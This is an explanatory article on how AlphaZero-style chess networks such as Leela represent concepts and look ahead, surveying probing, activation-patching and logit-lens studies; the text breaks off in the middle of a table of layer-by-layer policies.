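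The visit counts also leave out part of what the search found about C. C's average value is nearly as high as B's and well above A's, but A and C have the same target because A's high prior gave it extra visits. (The averages in the table would produce these counts if they stayed fixed and the constant c in the selection rule were 1.5.) Similarly, Grill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* that when a search discovers a strong move late, it may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect this.

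The network learns to predict the value only from the game's final result. If it gave +0.30 and the player lost, the gradient is 2 × (0.30 + 1) = 2.6, and training lowers the value. The gradient is the same whether the player lost because of an exposed king already visible in the position or because of a blunder forty moves later. If 100 similar positions led to 60 wins, 30 draws and 10 losses, the value that minimises the squared error is the mean result, +0.50. A network that gives this value has learned how good such positions are from examples that don't include the reasons for the results.

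AlphaZero's designers could have kept more information for training. KataGo's ownership predictions, for example, teach its network something about where a game was won, and a chess program could store principal variations and learn to predict them. AlphaZero stores neither, so premise 2, that training doesn't reward readable reasons, understates the problem, because training also never receives the reasons that the search found.

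### Why repetition still builds strategy

Even so, the reasons often affect what the network learns, because its input is the board. For example, a queen might be able to capture a pawn in 100 training positions. In 80 of them the search rejects the capture because the queen would be trapped, and in the other 20 it favours the capture. Training can lower the loss a little by making all such captures less likely. It can lower the loss further by making the capture's score depend on whether the queen has an escape square, since this separates the 80 positions from the 20. The targets don't include escape squares, but the board shows them, and training strengthens any pattern on the board that helps predict the target.

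The network also has too few weights to store the correction from each training example separately. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million weights, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), and it trained on about 2.9 billion examples, or roughly 100 per weight. Corrections that help across many positions add up, while those that help in one position and hurt in others tend to cancel out.

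Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on 15.3 billion win percentages from Stockfish, each for one move in one position, without any lines of play. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it must have learned patterns from these numbers alone that carry over to new positions.

In self-play, the gains also build on each other. Once the network gives a lower value to positions with a trapped queen, the next search can detect the danger a few moves before the queen is lost. Training then adjusts the network's outputs for those earlier positions. After enough rounds, a single run of the network can reflect consequences that originally took a long search to find.

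### Search as policy improvement

Grill and colleagues worked out what a search does to the policy in mathematical terms. They showed that the visit shares approximate the list of probabilities y that maximises

q · y − λ · KL(p, y)

Here q is the list of average values and p is the policy before the search. The first part is the average value a player would expect from choosing moves with probabilities y. KL(p, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p × log(p / y) over all moves. It is zero when y equals p and grows as y moves away from it, so the second part is a penalty for departing from the policy. Optimisation with a penalty of this kind is called regularized. Its strength is

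λ = c · √N / (M + N)

for N simulations and M legal moves, so the penalty shrinks as the search gets longer. With the average values from the example held fixed, the solution changes like this:

| Simulations | λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 800 | 0.053 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 80,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

A short search mostly adjusts the policy, while a very long one nearly ignores it and puts almost everything on the move with the highest average. If the solution stays constant, Grill and colleagues prove that no visit share differs from it by more than (M − 1) / (M + N), which is 0.0025 for three moves and 800 simulations. (They add one visit to every move to make the calculation easier.)

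The formula also explains why the target is better than the policy. Leaving the policy unchanged incurs no penalty, so the best y must have an expected value at least as high as the policy's. In the example, the policy's expected value is 0.6 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.017, and the target's is 0.167 after 800 simulations. This improvement is real only to the extent that the average values are accurate. Those values come mostly from the network itself, so a systematic misjudgement can persist through both search and training.

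Grill and colleagues then replaced the visit shares with the exact solution. The new version outperformed the original on video games and simulated control tasks, and its performance dropped much less with few simulations. So visit counts lose useful information, especially after short searches. But the exact solution contains no reasons either, since it depends only on the average values, the policy and λ.

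### Playing without the search

If training really moves strategy into the weights, a network should play well with its search switched off. AlphaGo Zero's network did so in 2017, though it was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker than the full program. Ruoss and colleagues later ran a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and a Leela network called T82, each with and without search. Monroe and colleagues tested a newer Leela network without search and tied their ratings to the same reference player, so the numbers are roughly comparable:

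| Network | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela T82 | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela, tested in 2026 | 2,374 | 2,466 | not tested |

"Policy only" means playing the move with the highest policy probability after one run of the network. "Value only" means running the network on the position after every legal move and choosing the best, which looks one move ahead. On puzzles, the value method is about 150 Elo points stronger, according to Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024).

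The newest network's policy is about 600 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero's. Looking just one move ahead, the network plays about as well as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations, so its weights now provide strength that once required a search. Search with 400 simulations still adds 566 points to T82, which gives it an expected score of about 96% against its own policy alone, and programs run far more simulations than that in serious games.

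It is uncertain how strong this is in human terms. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) note in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that Ruoss and colleagues' transformer was rated 2,895 in fast online games against people but 2,299 in the tournament with other programs. They prefer "master" to "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested one in slow games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the newer Leela network won all five games against a player rated above 2,100. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the full programs' ratings in April 2026 as 3,444 for Leela and 3,652 for Stockfish, but these come from yet another list, so subtracting 2,374 from 3,444 would not give the strength that search adds.

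Without search, the newer Leela network solved fewer forced mates as they got longer: 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. This is partly because longer mates require more correct moves in a row. When Miłosz and colleagues examined the network's puzzle mistakes, the correct move was its second choice in 71% of them. Training had often made the correct move a strong candidate but not the first choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied similar failures in another Leela network and found that the training target would have put almost all its weight on the winning move, so visit counts are probably not the main cause.

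Miłosz and colleagues also trained the newer network further on games it played without search, rewarding it for results instead of for matching visit counts. Their best version gained only about 17 Elo points. They trained another copy directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it lost about 258 Elo points in full games. They blame the narrow choice of training positions. Every puzzle has a winning line to find, while most positions in a game do not, so the network probably got worse at judging quiet positions. Those are also the positions that a search tree helps least to explain.

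## Human chess concepts inside the network

A search tree explains quiet moves poorly because its lines end in values that the network gives without reasons. If the reasons exist anywhere, they are in the network's activations. Researchers started by checking the activations for concepts that chess players already name, such as mobility and king safety. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) did this with AlphaZero itself, and much of the later work builds on its method.

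"The network has the concept of king safety" can mean at least three things, from weakest to strongest:

- The concept is decodable: someone can work it out from the activations with a simple calculation.
- The concept is computed: the network's layers did part of the work, so it is easier to decode from the activations than from the board.
- The concept is used: changing the activations that carry it changes the policy or the value.

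The number of knights White has left can be decoded from AlphaZero's activations, but it can also be counted directly from the input. A network might also compute whether a king is exposed without using the result to choose its move. A faithful explanation of a move should therefore include a concept only if the network used it to choose that move.

### Linear probes and their baselines

A linear probe is a small model that researchers train on the activations of a finished network, whose own weights they leave alone. It is a weighted sum:

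g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations after a given layer, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. To train a probe for mobility, McGrath and colleagues ran 100,000 positions through the network and calculated the mobility score of each with Stockfish 8, an older version with a hand-written evaluation. They then looked for the w and b that brought g(z) closest to those scores. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed most of them to zero, so the probe had to rely on a small part of the layer.

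They scored each probe on 30,000 positions it had not seen. For concepts with a numerical value, the score is

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error of always guessing the average)

If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 4 and the probe's squared error is 1, r² is 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, half the positions contain the concept and half don't, and accuracy is rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

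The probe is simple because a more powerful one could compute king safety from the locations of the pieces, and we would then learn little about the network from its success. But even a weighted sum can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so a probe's score needs a baseline.

One baseline is a probe trained on the raw input. It can count knights perfectly by summing the entries in the knight grid, but it cannot reliably determine whether a bishop attacks the queen. That depends on where both pieces stand and whether the squares between them are empty, while a weighted sum adds each square's contribution separately. If a probe succeeds on the tenth layer but fails on the input, the layers in between have computed something that the probe could not compute from the input itself.

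The network's layers might make a concept detectable by a probe by accident, though. Even a network with random weights mixes the squares together in thousands of ways, and some of these mixtures may help the probe. Probing an untrained network of the same design measures this effect. A further control replaces the concept with random labels to check that the probe cannot fit arbitrary labels equally well.

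These comparisons separate computed concepts from merely decodable ones, but "computed" has a narrow meaning here. The input already contains all the information about the position, so a layer can't add any, but it can put that information into a form that a weighted sum can use. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the longer preprint of the study, uses the analogy of an encrypted picture, which contains as much information as the original but is of no use to someone looking at it.

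### AlphaZero's concepts during training

McGrath and colleagues took their positions from 100,000 human games chosen at random from the ChessBase archive. Their concepts were the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation and 116 more that they programmed themselves, such as forks, pins and details of pawn structure. They trained a separate probe for each concept on the output of each of the network's 20 blocks, most of which are pairs of layers. They repeated this for copies of the network saved during a million-step training run, using the same positions throughout so that any change in a probe's score came from the network.

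For many concepts, the score stayed low until about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training, and then climbed quickly. In the trained network, it typically rose over the early blocks and levelled off by about the tenth. Even Stockfish's total evaluation, which combines all its terms, reached an r² above 0.75 at the tenth block from 64,000 steps onwards. Scores for these concepts were low in the raw input and the untrained network, and scores for random labels were zero everywhere. So the network had learned to compute something close to many human concepts, although they were not part of its training. A second training run from a different random start produced similar results.

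Some concepts could be decoded without the network computing them. Each side's piece count, for example, was easy to read from the input and from every block, at every stage of training. A few other concepts never scored much above zero, and those involving pawns scored lowest. This may be partly because information about pawns is spread over many squares, and the penalty on the probe's weights stops it from reading all of them. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing from the network.

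A linear probe's ability to predict Stockfish's threat score from AlphaZero's activations rose during training, then fell as AlphaZero grew stronger. The network still represented threats, since another probe could accurately predict whether the side to move could capture the opponent's queen. But Stockfish's score also assigns a value to each threat, and the stronger network may have valued threats differently. It may also have spread the information too widely for the probe to recover. Threats were also harder to decode from the later blocks of the trained network. Those blocks may have used the information and then discarded it, or kept it in a form that no weighted sum of activations can recover. A linear probe cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

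McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe predicted a much better score for White than Stockfish's formula gave, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The formula can ignore a hanging queen because Stockfish runs an extra search to play out captures before applying it. AlphaZero has no such search, so its network has to take the capture into account. In these positions, the probe's prediction was probably a more accurate evaluation than the score it was trained to predict.

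In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) used public Leela networks of almost the same design to repeat part of the study. They tested eight concepts and a set of random labels at 12 stages of training, and their results closely resembled those of the original study.

### Which concepts predict the value

McGrath and colleagues also asked which concepts go along with AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. For each saved network, they looked for the weights that best reproduced its value:

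v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is a list of concept scores calculated directly from the board, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and +1. When c contained only the differences between the two sides in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights started near zero and approached the textbook values by 128,000 steps. The textbook values are about three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

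They then used six of Stockfish's broader terms. Material and space had a detectable weight after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility had a detectable weight only after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially from 32,000 on, when probes also began to detect these concepts in the network. Imbalance, which rewards combinations such as a pair of bishops, ended with a weight of about zero. Probes could detect it in the early blocks but not in the last one, which is consistent with it playing no direct part in the value.

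Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between saved networks before seeing any of these results. In Kramnik's view, AlphaZero at 16,000 steps misjudged material in complicated positions and lost it in bad exchanges. The network at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000. The network at 64,000 steps beat the one at 32,000 by 79 wins to one, with 20 draws, and Kramnik attributed this mainly to a better understanding of king safety. The order he found, material first and then king safety, is about the same as the regression's.

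### The same opening, opposite replies

The Ruy Lopez is one of the oldest chess openings. After White's third move, a bishop to b5, Black's two main replies are the Berlin defence, which brings out a knight to f6, and a pawn move to a6. Many players now consider them equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starts and compared the policies after a million steps:

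| Training run | Berlin defence | Pawn to a6 | Bishop to c5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Two of the four networks strongly prefer one reply, and the other two strongly prefer another. A small early difference probably grew because a move with a higher prior gets more visits in the search, and more visits then raise its prior.

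The split does not harm AlphaZero's play, but it limits what a list of concepts can explain. Retraining produced a very similar pattern of decodable concepts but reversed the policy in this position. Knowing that a network can represent mobility, material and king safety is therefore not enough to predict which reply it prefers. Explaining why run 2 chose the Berlin would require knowing how that network combined its concepts in the position, and perhaps how chance affected its training.

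### Unfamiliar starting positions

A network that really has a concept should still have it in positions unlike those it trained on. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) using Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces before the game. The rules and general principles stay the same, but memorised openings become useless.

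They studied the transformer by Ruoss and colleagues, which learned from Stockfish's evaluations of positions rather than from self-play, so their results bear on AlphaZero only indirectly. They chose six concepts, including knight outposts, open lines and control of the centre. They used an existing collection of 1,500 labelled positions for ordinary chess, and experts labelled 240 new ones for Chess960, 40 for each concept. They then trained three types of probe.

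Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on Chess960 for every concept. The best type of probe recognised knight outposts with 83.6% accuracy in ordinary positions and 72.4% in Chess960. The paper describes the drops as 10–20%, but its table shows drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points, with an average of roughly 8. For control of the centre, one probe's accuracy fell only from 70.6% to 69.2%.

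Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and does not understand the concepts, but their results are not enough to support this. Probe performance could also drop because the network represents an outpost in Chess960 well but with somewhat different activations, which a probe trained on ordinary positions would miss. Training probes on Chess960 alone should distinguish between these explanations. Those probes often did even worse, but they had only 240 training positions, which is very few for a layer with 1,024 activations per token.

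Their other main finding is that accuracy fell with depth, from around 80–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They interpret this as human concepts giving way to "alien" ones. In AlphaZero, accuracy declined similarly for threats and imbalance but levelled off for most concepts. Lomasov and colleagues report no baseline from the raw input or from an untrained network, so the high accuracy in the early layers may partly reflect what was already easy to read from the board. Their results show that the concepts can be decoded from the network, but leave open whether the network computed them.

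### Why a decoded concept is not yet a reason

Suppose probes indicate that Black's king is exposed, White is a pawn down and White's pieces are mobile. The network playing White gives a knight move a probability of 80%. One plausible explanation is that the move helps attack the king. The probes give this explanation some support, but it could be unfaithful to the network's computation in several ways.

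The probe may be detecting something that accompanies an exposed king, such as missing pawns on that side of the board. Testing it on new positions would not reveal the mistake, because the two go together there as well. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that changing the board to separate concepts is often impossible. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from a rook, it cannot move to safety without exposing the king to check.

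The real reason for a move may also be something that nobody thought to test. To look beyond their list of concepts, McGrath and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels, to each of the network's 20 blocks separately. This method approximates the 256 activations for each square as a sum of 36 recurring patterns, or factors. Some of the resulting 720 factors were easy to interpret. One in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, and one in the eighteenth seemed to mark good squares to move to. But most factors in the later blocks, which are closest to the choice of a move, remained unexplained.

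Finally, even a perfect set of probes would only describe the position, not give reasons for a move. Unlike the terms in the old Stockfish's table, probe readings don't add up to a score. We can't tell from them whether the network ranked the knight move first because of the exposed king, despite it, or for unrelated reasons.

Maia-2 shows that a concept can be decodable from a network without being used to choose a move. The network was trained on human games to predict a person's move, given the player's rating. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. They trained probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to individual pieces, at each of 11 rating levels. The average accuracy was about 96% and hardly varied with the rating, so the network represented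 the concepts about as well when it predicted the blunder as when it predicted the best move.

The information was also good enough to play well with. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves, the network's rate of finding the best move for the weakest players rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2 is supposed to reproduce mistakes, whereas AlphaZero's training never rewards ignoring a threat. Even so, the experiment shows that a high probe score for a concept doesn't prove that the concept influences the move.

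### Testing whether the network uses a concept

A more direct approach is to build positions in which a player who lacks the concept will lose. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, did this for Hex, a game played on a board of hexagonal cells. One player tries to connect the top and bottom edges with a chain of pieces, and the other tries to connect the left and right. A basic concept is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them and filling either cell would connect the pieces. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other.

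Lovering and colleagues took a public AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex on a 9 by 9 board and studied nine concepts at 21 stages of its training. As an unusual control for their probes, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the shapes that matter in Hex. They then subtracted the probes' accuracy on shuffled boards from their accuracy on real ones, and found a clear difference for most concepts.

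They also made 100 test boards for each concept. In the bridge tests, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the program loses unless it fills the other. By the end of training, the program passed the tests for all the concepts that help to connect pieces. The full program, with search, began to pass before the policy alone did, and test performance generally began to improve before the probes did. This suggests that the search found the winning replies first and the network then learned them through training.

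The program did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. A good player never wastes a move on one, but the trained program did so in about a quarter of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it has no reason to avoid such moves when they don't change the outcome. Training can therefore give the network little incentive to use a concept, even one that is correct and useful to people.

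Passing the tests shows that the program can act as the concept requires, but not that the activations found by the probe are responsible. A player who followed one cruder rule, to block any chain that is about to win, could also pass all the tests for connecting concepts, although the program's results differed somewhat between concepts. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the program misplays a bridge on the boards where its activations fail to register one.

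Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, examined the small evaluation network in Stockfish 14.1, which did not learn by AlphaZero's method. That version still included the hand-written formula, so they could compare the two on 100,000 positions. They estimated the importance of each term by its Shapley value, which is the average improvement in r² from adding that term to every possible combination of the others:

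| Term | Network | Hand-written formula |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |

"Winnable" lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win, and a passed pawn has no enemy pawns in its way. According to the paper, all 13 terms together account for less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. The paper's Shapley values, which should add up to the share explained, total about 75%. Either way, the terms fail to capture a good deal of the network's evaluation.

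King safety matters less than a quarter as much for the network as for Stockfish's formula, and probes could not read it well from the network's first hidden layer. Yet in positions where the two disagreed about who was winning, the network evaluated attacks on the king more accurately. The formula often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could immediately attack the king. The network had apparently learned its own way to evaluate this danger. A probe built from Stockfish's definition of king safety can miss a better version of the same concept.

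These importance figures are also correlations between the terms and the network's evaluation. Computing them involves no change to the network's activations, so they cannot establish use in the strict sense.

Sandmann and colleagues intervened on the activations of a 15-layer Leela network. For each legal move in a position, they calculated how much it would change one of Stockfish 8's evaluation terms, such as the threats the opponent is making. They averaged these changes, weighted by the policy's probabilities, to measure how strongly the policy favours moves that reduce such threats. Then they found the direction of change in the activations that would shift this average most, and pushed the activations that way.

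Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations at one late layer in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This raised its success on 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%. At the best setting, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random pushes of the same size had much less effect. So a human term describes, at least roughly, how these activations affect the network's choice of moves. But the researchers chose the direction for its effect on the policy, not because a probe had found threats there. The network may contain nothing that corresponds to Stockfish's score for threats, even though the push changes how cautious its moves look by that score.

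## Calculation inside the network, and when it is overruled

A player may justify a move by a feature of the current position, such as an exposed king. Strong players also often give reasons about positions that haven't arisen yet. For example, the knight goes to g6 because a pawn has to take it and the rook then gives checkmate. An AlphaZero-style program works out such lines in its search tree, but Leela's network finds many of these moves in a single run with the search switched off. It might recognise a familiar type of position, as a player spots a knight fork from the arrangement of the pieces. Or its layers might calculate, working out some of the later moves and using them to choose the first.

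Good play alone doesn't show whether a network calculates or relies on learned patterns. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess transformer with 270 million weights and tested it on positions very unlike its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found good ones in unusual puzzles, so it had not simply memorised whole positions. In variants such as Chess960, it was weaker than programs that search explicitly. These results could come from a network that calculates a little or from one that has learned many flexible patterns.

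### What would count as look-ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gave the first evidence of look-ahead from inside Leela. A network looks ahead, in the paper's sense, if it represents future moves in its activations and its choice of the current move depends on those representations. Look-ahead requires less than search because it can follow a single line of play, while a search compares several.

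Leela calculates its final score for a move from the activations on only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. This suggests where to look for information about a future move, because the earlier layers may also keep it on that move's squares.

The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so Leela's choice is the first move, the opponent's reply is the second, and Leela's follow-up is the third. What chess players call a mate in two therefore takes three moves. In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. If Leela looks ahead here, the activations on h4 should affect how highly it rates the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

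Most chess positions would be useless for this test, because a player can handle them without calculating. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning first move and a recorded best line. They removed the easy ones using a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 weights. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10%, while the full network gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was more or less forced. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

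### Activation patching

To find out which activations matter, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on an altered copy of it. Then they ran it on the original puzzle again, but at one layer they replaced the activations on a single square with those from the altered copy, and the remaining layers ran as usual. If the probability of the right move dropped, the replaced activations had contained information that the network needed.

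Jenner and colleagues generated hundreds of small changes for each puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and looked for one that pushed the full network's probability for the right move below 10% but left the small network's output almost unchanged. The altered position then differs from the original in a detail that matters mainly to someone who calculates. A cruder change, such as removing the rook, would spoil the combination in a way that any network could detect.

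They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. In the knight example, the two inputs differed only at h6, so as expected, patching that square had the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, the square of the future checkmate. In the last layers, it was g6, from which the policy output takes its score for the knight move.

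The same happened across the whole set. At layer 10 (the papers number Leela's 15 layers from 0 to 14), patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded the first move's target and the altered square, then found the most influential of the 61 other squares in each puzzle. Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%.

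### From the third move's square to the first

If information about the checkmate is stored on h4, it has to reach g6 before the network chooses a move. In a transformer, information moves between squares through components called attention heads. Leela has 24 in each layer. For every position, each head computes a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that determine how much information each square receives from each other square.

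When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. They set this one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights in the whole network, and in more than 10% of the puzzles the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect.

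Other heads seem to calculate what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose weights follow the knight's moves, 27 the bishop's and 29 the rook's. In the example, a rook head could pass information from h4 along the lines a rook there would attack, even though no rook stands on h4 yet. In puzzles with longer lines of play, where the third move still had consequences to calculate, the researchers blocked the information leaving that move's square in the heads for the relevant piece. The log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the information leaving a random square, made little difference.

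Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. A linear probe reads one list of activations, whereas this one compares two. For every square y it computes, apart from a constant,

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1)

where h_1 is the list of activations on the first move's target square, h_y is the list on y, and U and V are tables of learned weights that reduce each list from 768 numbers to 32. The formula copies the way an attention head calculates its weights. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square in 92% of puzzles that it had not seen in training.

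The same kind of probe, trained on a Leela network with random weights, reached 15%. Guessing among 64 squares would give 1.6%, so a probe can get part of the answer from any scrambled copy of the board. The rest of the 92% depends on what Leela learned and on the choice of puzzles. Leela had already solved every puzzle, and each had a single best line, without which nobody could predict the third move so reliably.

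### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles and concluded that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The count includes both sides' moves and starts with the current one, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. The evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the fifth move's square had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles. A probe predicted the seventh move poorly, though better than a probe on a random network did.

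Cruz also found that the mechanism is more specialised than the average results suggest. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the third move goes elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has much effect. Jenner and colleagues had also found weaker results for such puzzles, and their set consists mostly of sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the set, compared with 47% of the puzzles they started from.

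But the mechanism works at more than one distance. In five-move puzzles, the fifth move's square is important when the third and fourth moves form a sacrifice and a capture, just as the third move's square is important in shorter puzzles with the same arrangement. The same head appears to carry the information in both cases. This reuse would be unlikely if the network had learned a separate rule for each combination.

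To test whether Leela follows more than one line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, A and B, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the square of B's follow-up often raised the probability of A, and patching the square of A's follow-up often raised that of B. Leela's choice therefore depends on what comes after both moves. This is closer to search than Jenner and colleagues' results, but it does not show that the network compares the lines, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and anything that lowers B's raises A's.

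Patching the squares of the opponent's moves, the second and fourth in the sequence, had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves landed there too. This is puzzling because calculation requires considering the opponent's replies. Probes could still decode these moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

### Calculation or a very good pattern

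*Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes that these experiments reveal an algorithm or a form of reasoning, and calls "look-ahead" a fuzzy term. The objection has some force, because all of the main findings could follow from a learned pattern that includes the square of the third move. Suppose Leela had learned to sacrifice the knight on g6 if a pawn has to take it and a rook can reach h4. The activations on h4 would then affect the knight move, information would flow from h4 to g6, and a probe could learn to identify h4. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

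The rook heads are harder to explain this way, because they apply the rook's general way of moving to a square the rook has not reached yet. The reuse of one head at different distances is also harder to explain. Patterns that can combine any piece's moves with any square, and chain the results, are already most of what people mean by calculation. The remaining disagreement is about how general the machinery is, and puzzles with one forced line reveal little about that.

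For explaining moves, what we call the network's calculation matters less than what information it depends on. "Leela rates the knight move highly because the rook can then mate on h4" is a faithful explanation, at least in outline, if the rating depends on information about the rook move. The patching results support such explanations in many of the selected puzzles, but these are mostly forced lines, which a search tree can already explain. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and their results don't explain its quiet moves.

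### Reading a policy from every layer

Leela almost always got the puzzles in these experiments right. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann and colleagues, 2025; revised in 2026 as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*) looked at what happens inside the network when it gets a puzzle wrong.

Sandmann and colleagues began by asking what move Leela would choose if it stopped early. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total of activations, then rescales the total. To read a policy after layer 8, for example, they replaced what layers 9 to 14 would add with zeros, kept the rescaling, and passed the result to the network's ordinary policy output. The method is a version of the logit lens, which researchers first used on language models. It needs no extra training, so it can't introduce chess knowledge of its own.

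They then let these policies play each other, with 400 games for every pairing:

| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (normal output) | 2,268 |

The policies get stronger from almost every layer to the next, but very unevenly, with the last three layers accounting for about 60% of the total gain. The middle layers may contribute more than this share suggests, because training fitted the policy output to the activations after layer 14, and useful results in layer 8 may be in a form that the policy output can't use. The steep rise begins in layer 12, which contains the attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first.

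Preferences for particular moves change between layers much more than these ratings suggest. In one puzzle that Leela solves, Black has to sacrifice a knight on g3. The sacrifice is the top move after layer 6, with 26.7%. A queen check that loses the queen leads after layers 9 and 10, a rook move leads after layer 12 with 51.7%, and the knight sacrifice has 87.5% in the final output. Across 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the ranking of the moves bore little resemblance to the final one until about layer 12. In GPT-2, an early language model, the ranking of possible next words approaches the final one at a nearly steady rate.

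### Forgotten puzzles

Sometimes a middle layer ranks the right move first but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call puzzles where this happens "forgotten puzzles". To collect difficult ones, they filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had. They also required that Leela give more than 50% probability to each of the winning side's later moves when it reaches those positions, which means Leela can finish the combination once the first move has been played. They found 8,648 such puzzles, and they also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they tried.

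One of them is a mate in two for Black. Black captures on f1 with the queen, giving check. The queen has no protection there, and White's king can take it, but Black mates on the next move. Every other move loses. The policies after different layers show how the right move rises and then collapses:

| Policy read after | Queen takes f1 | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
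| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
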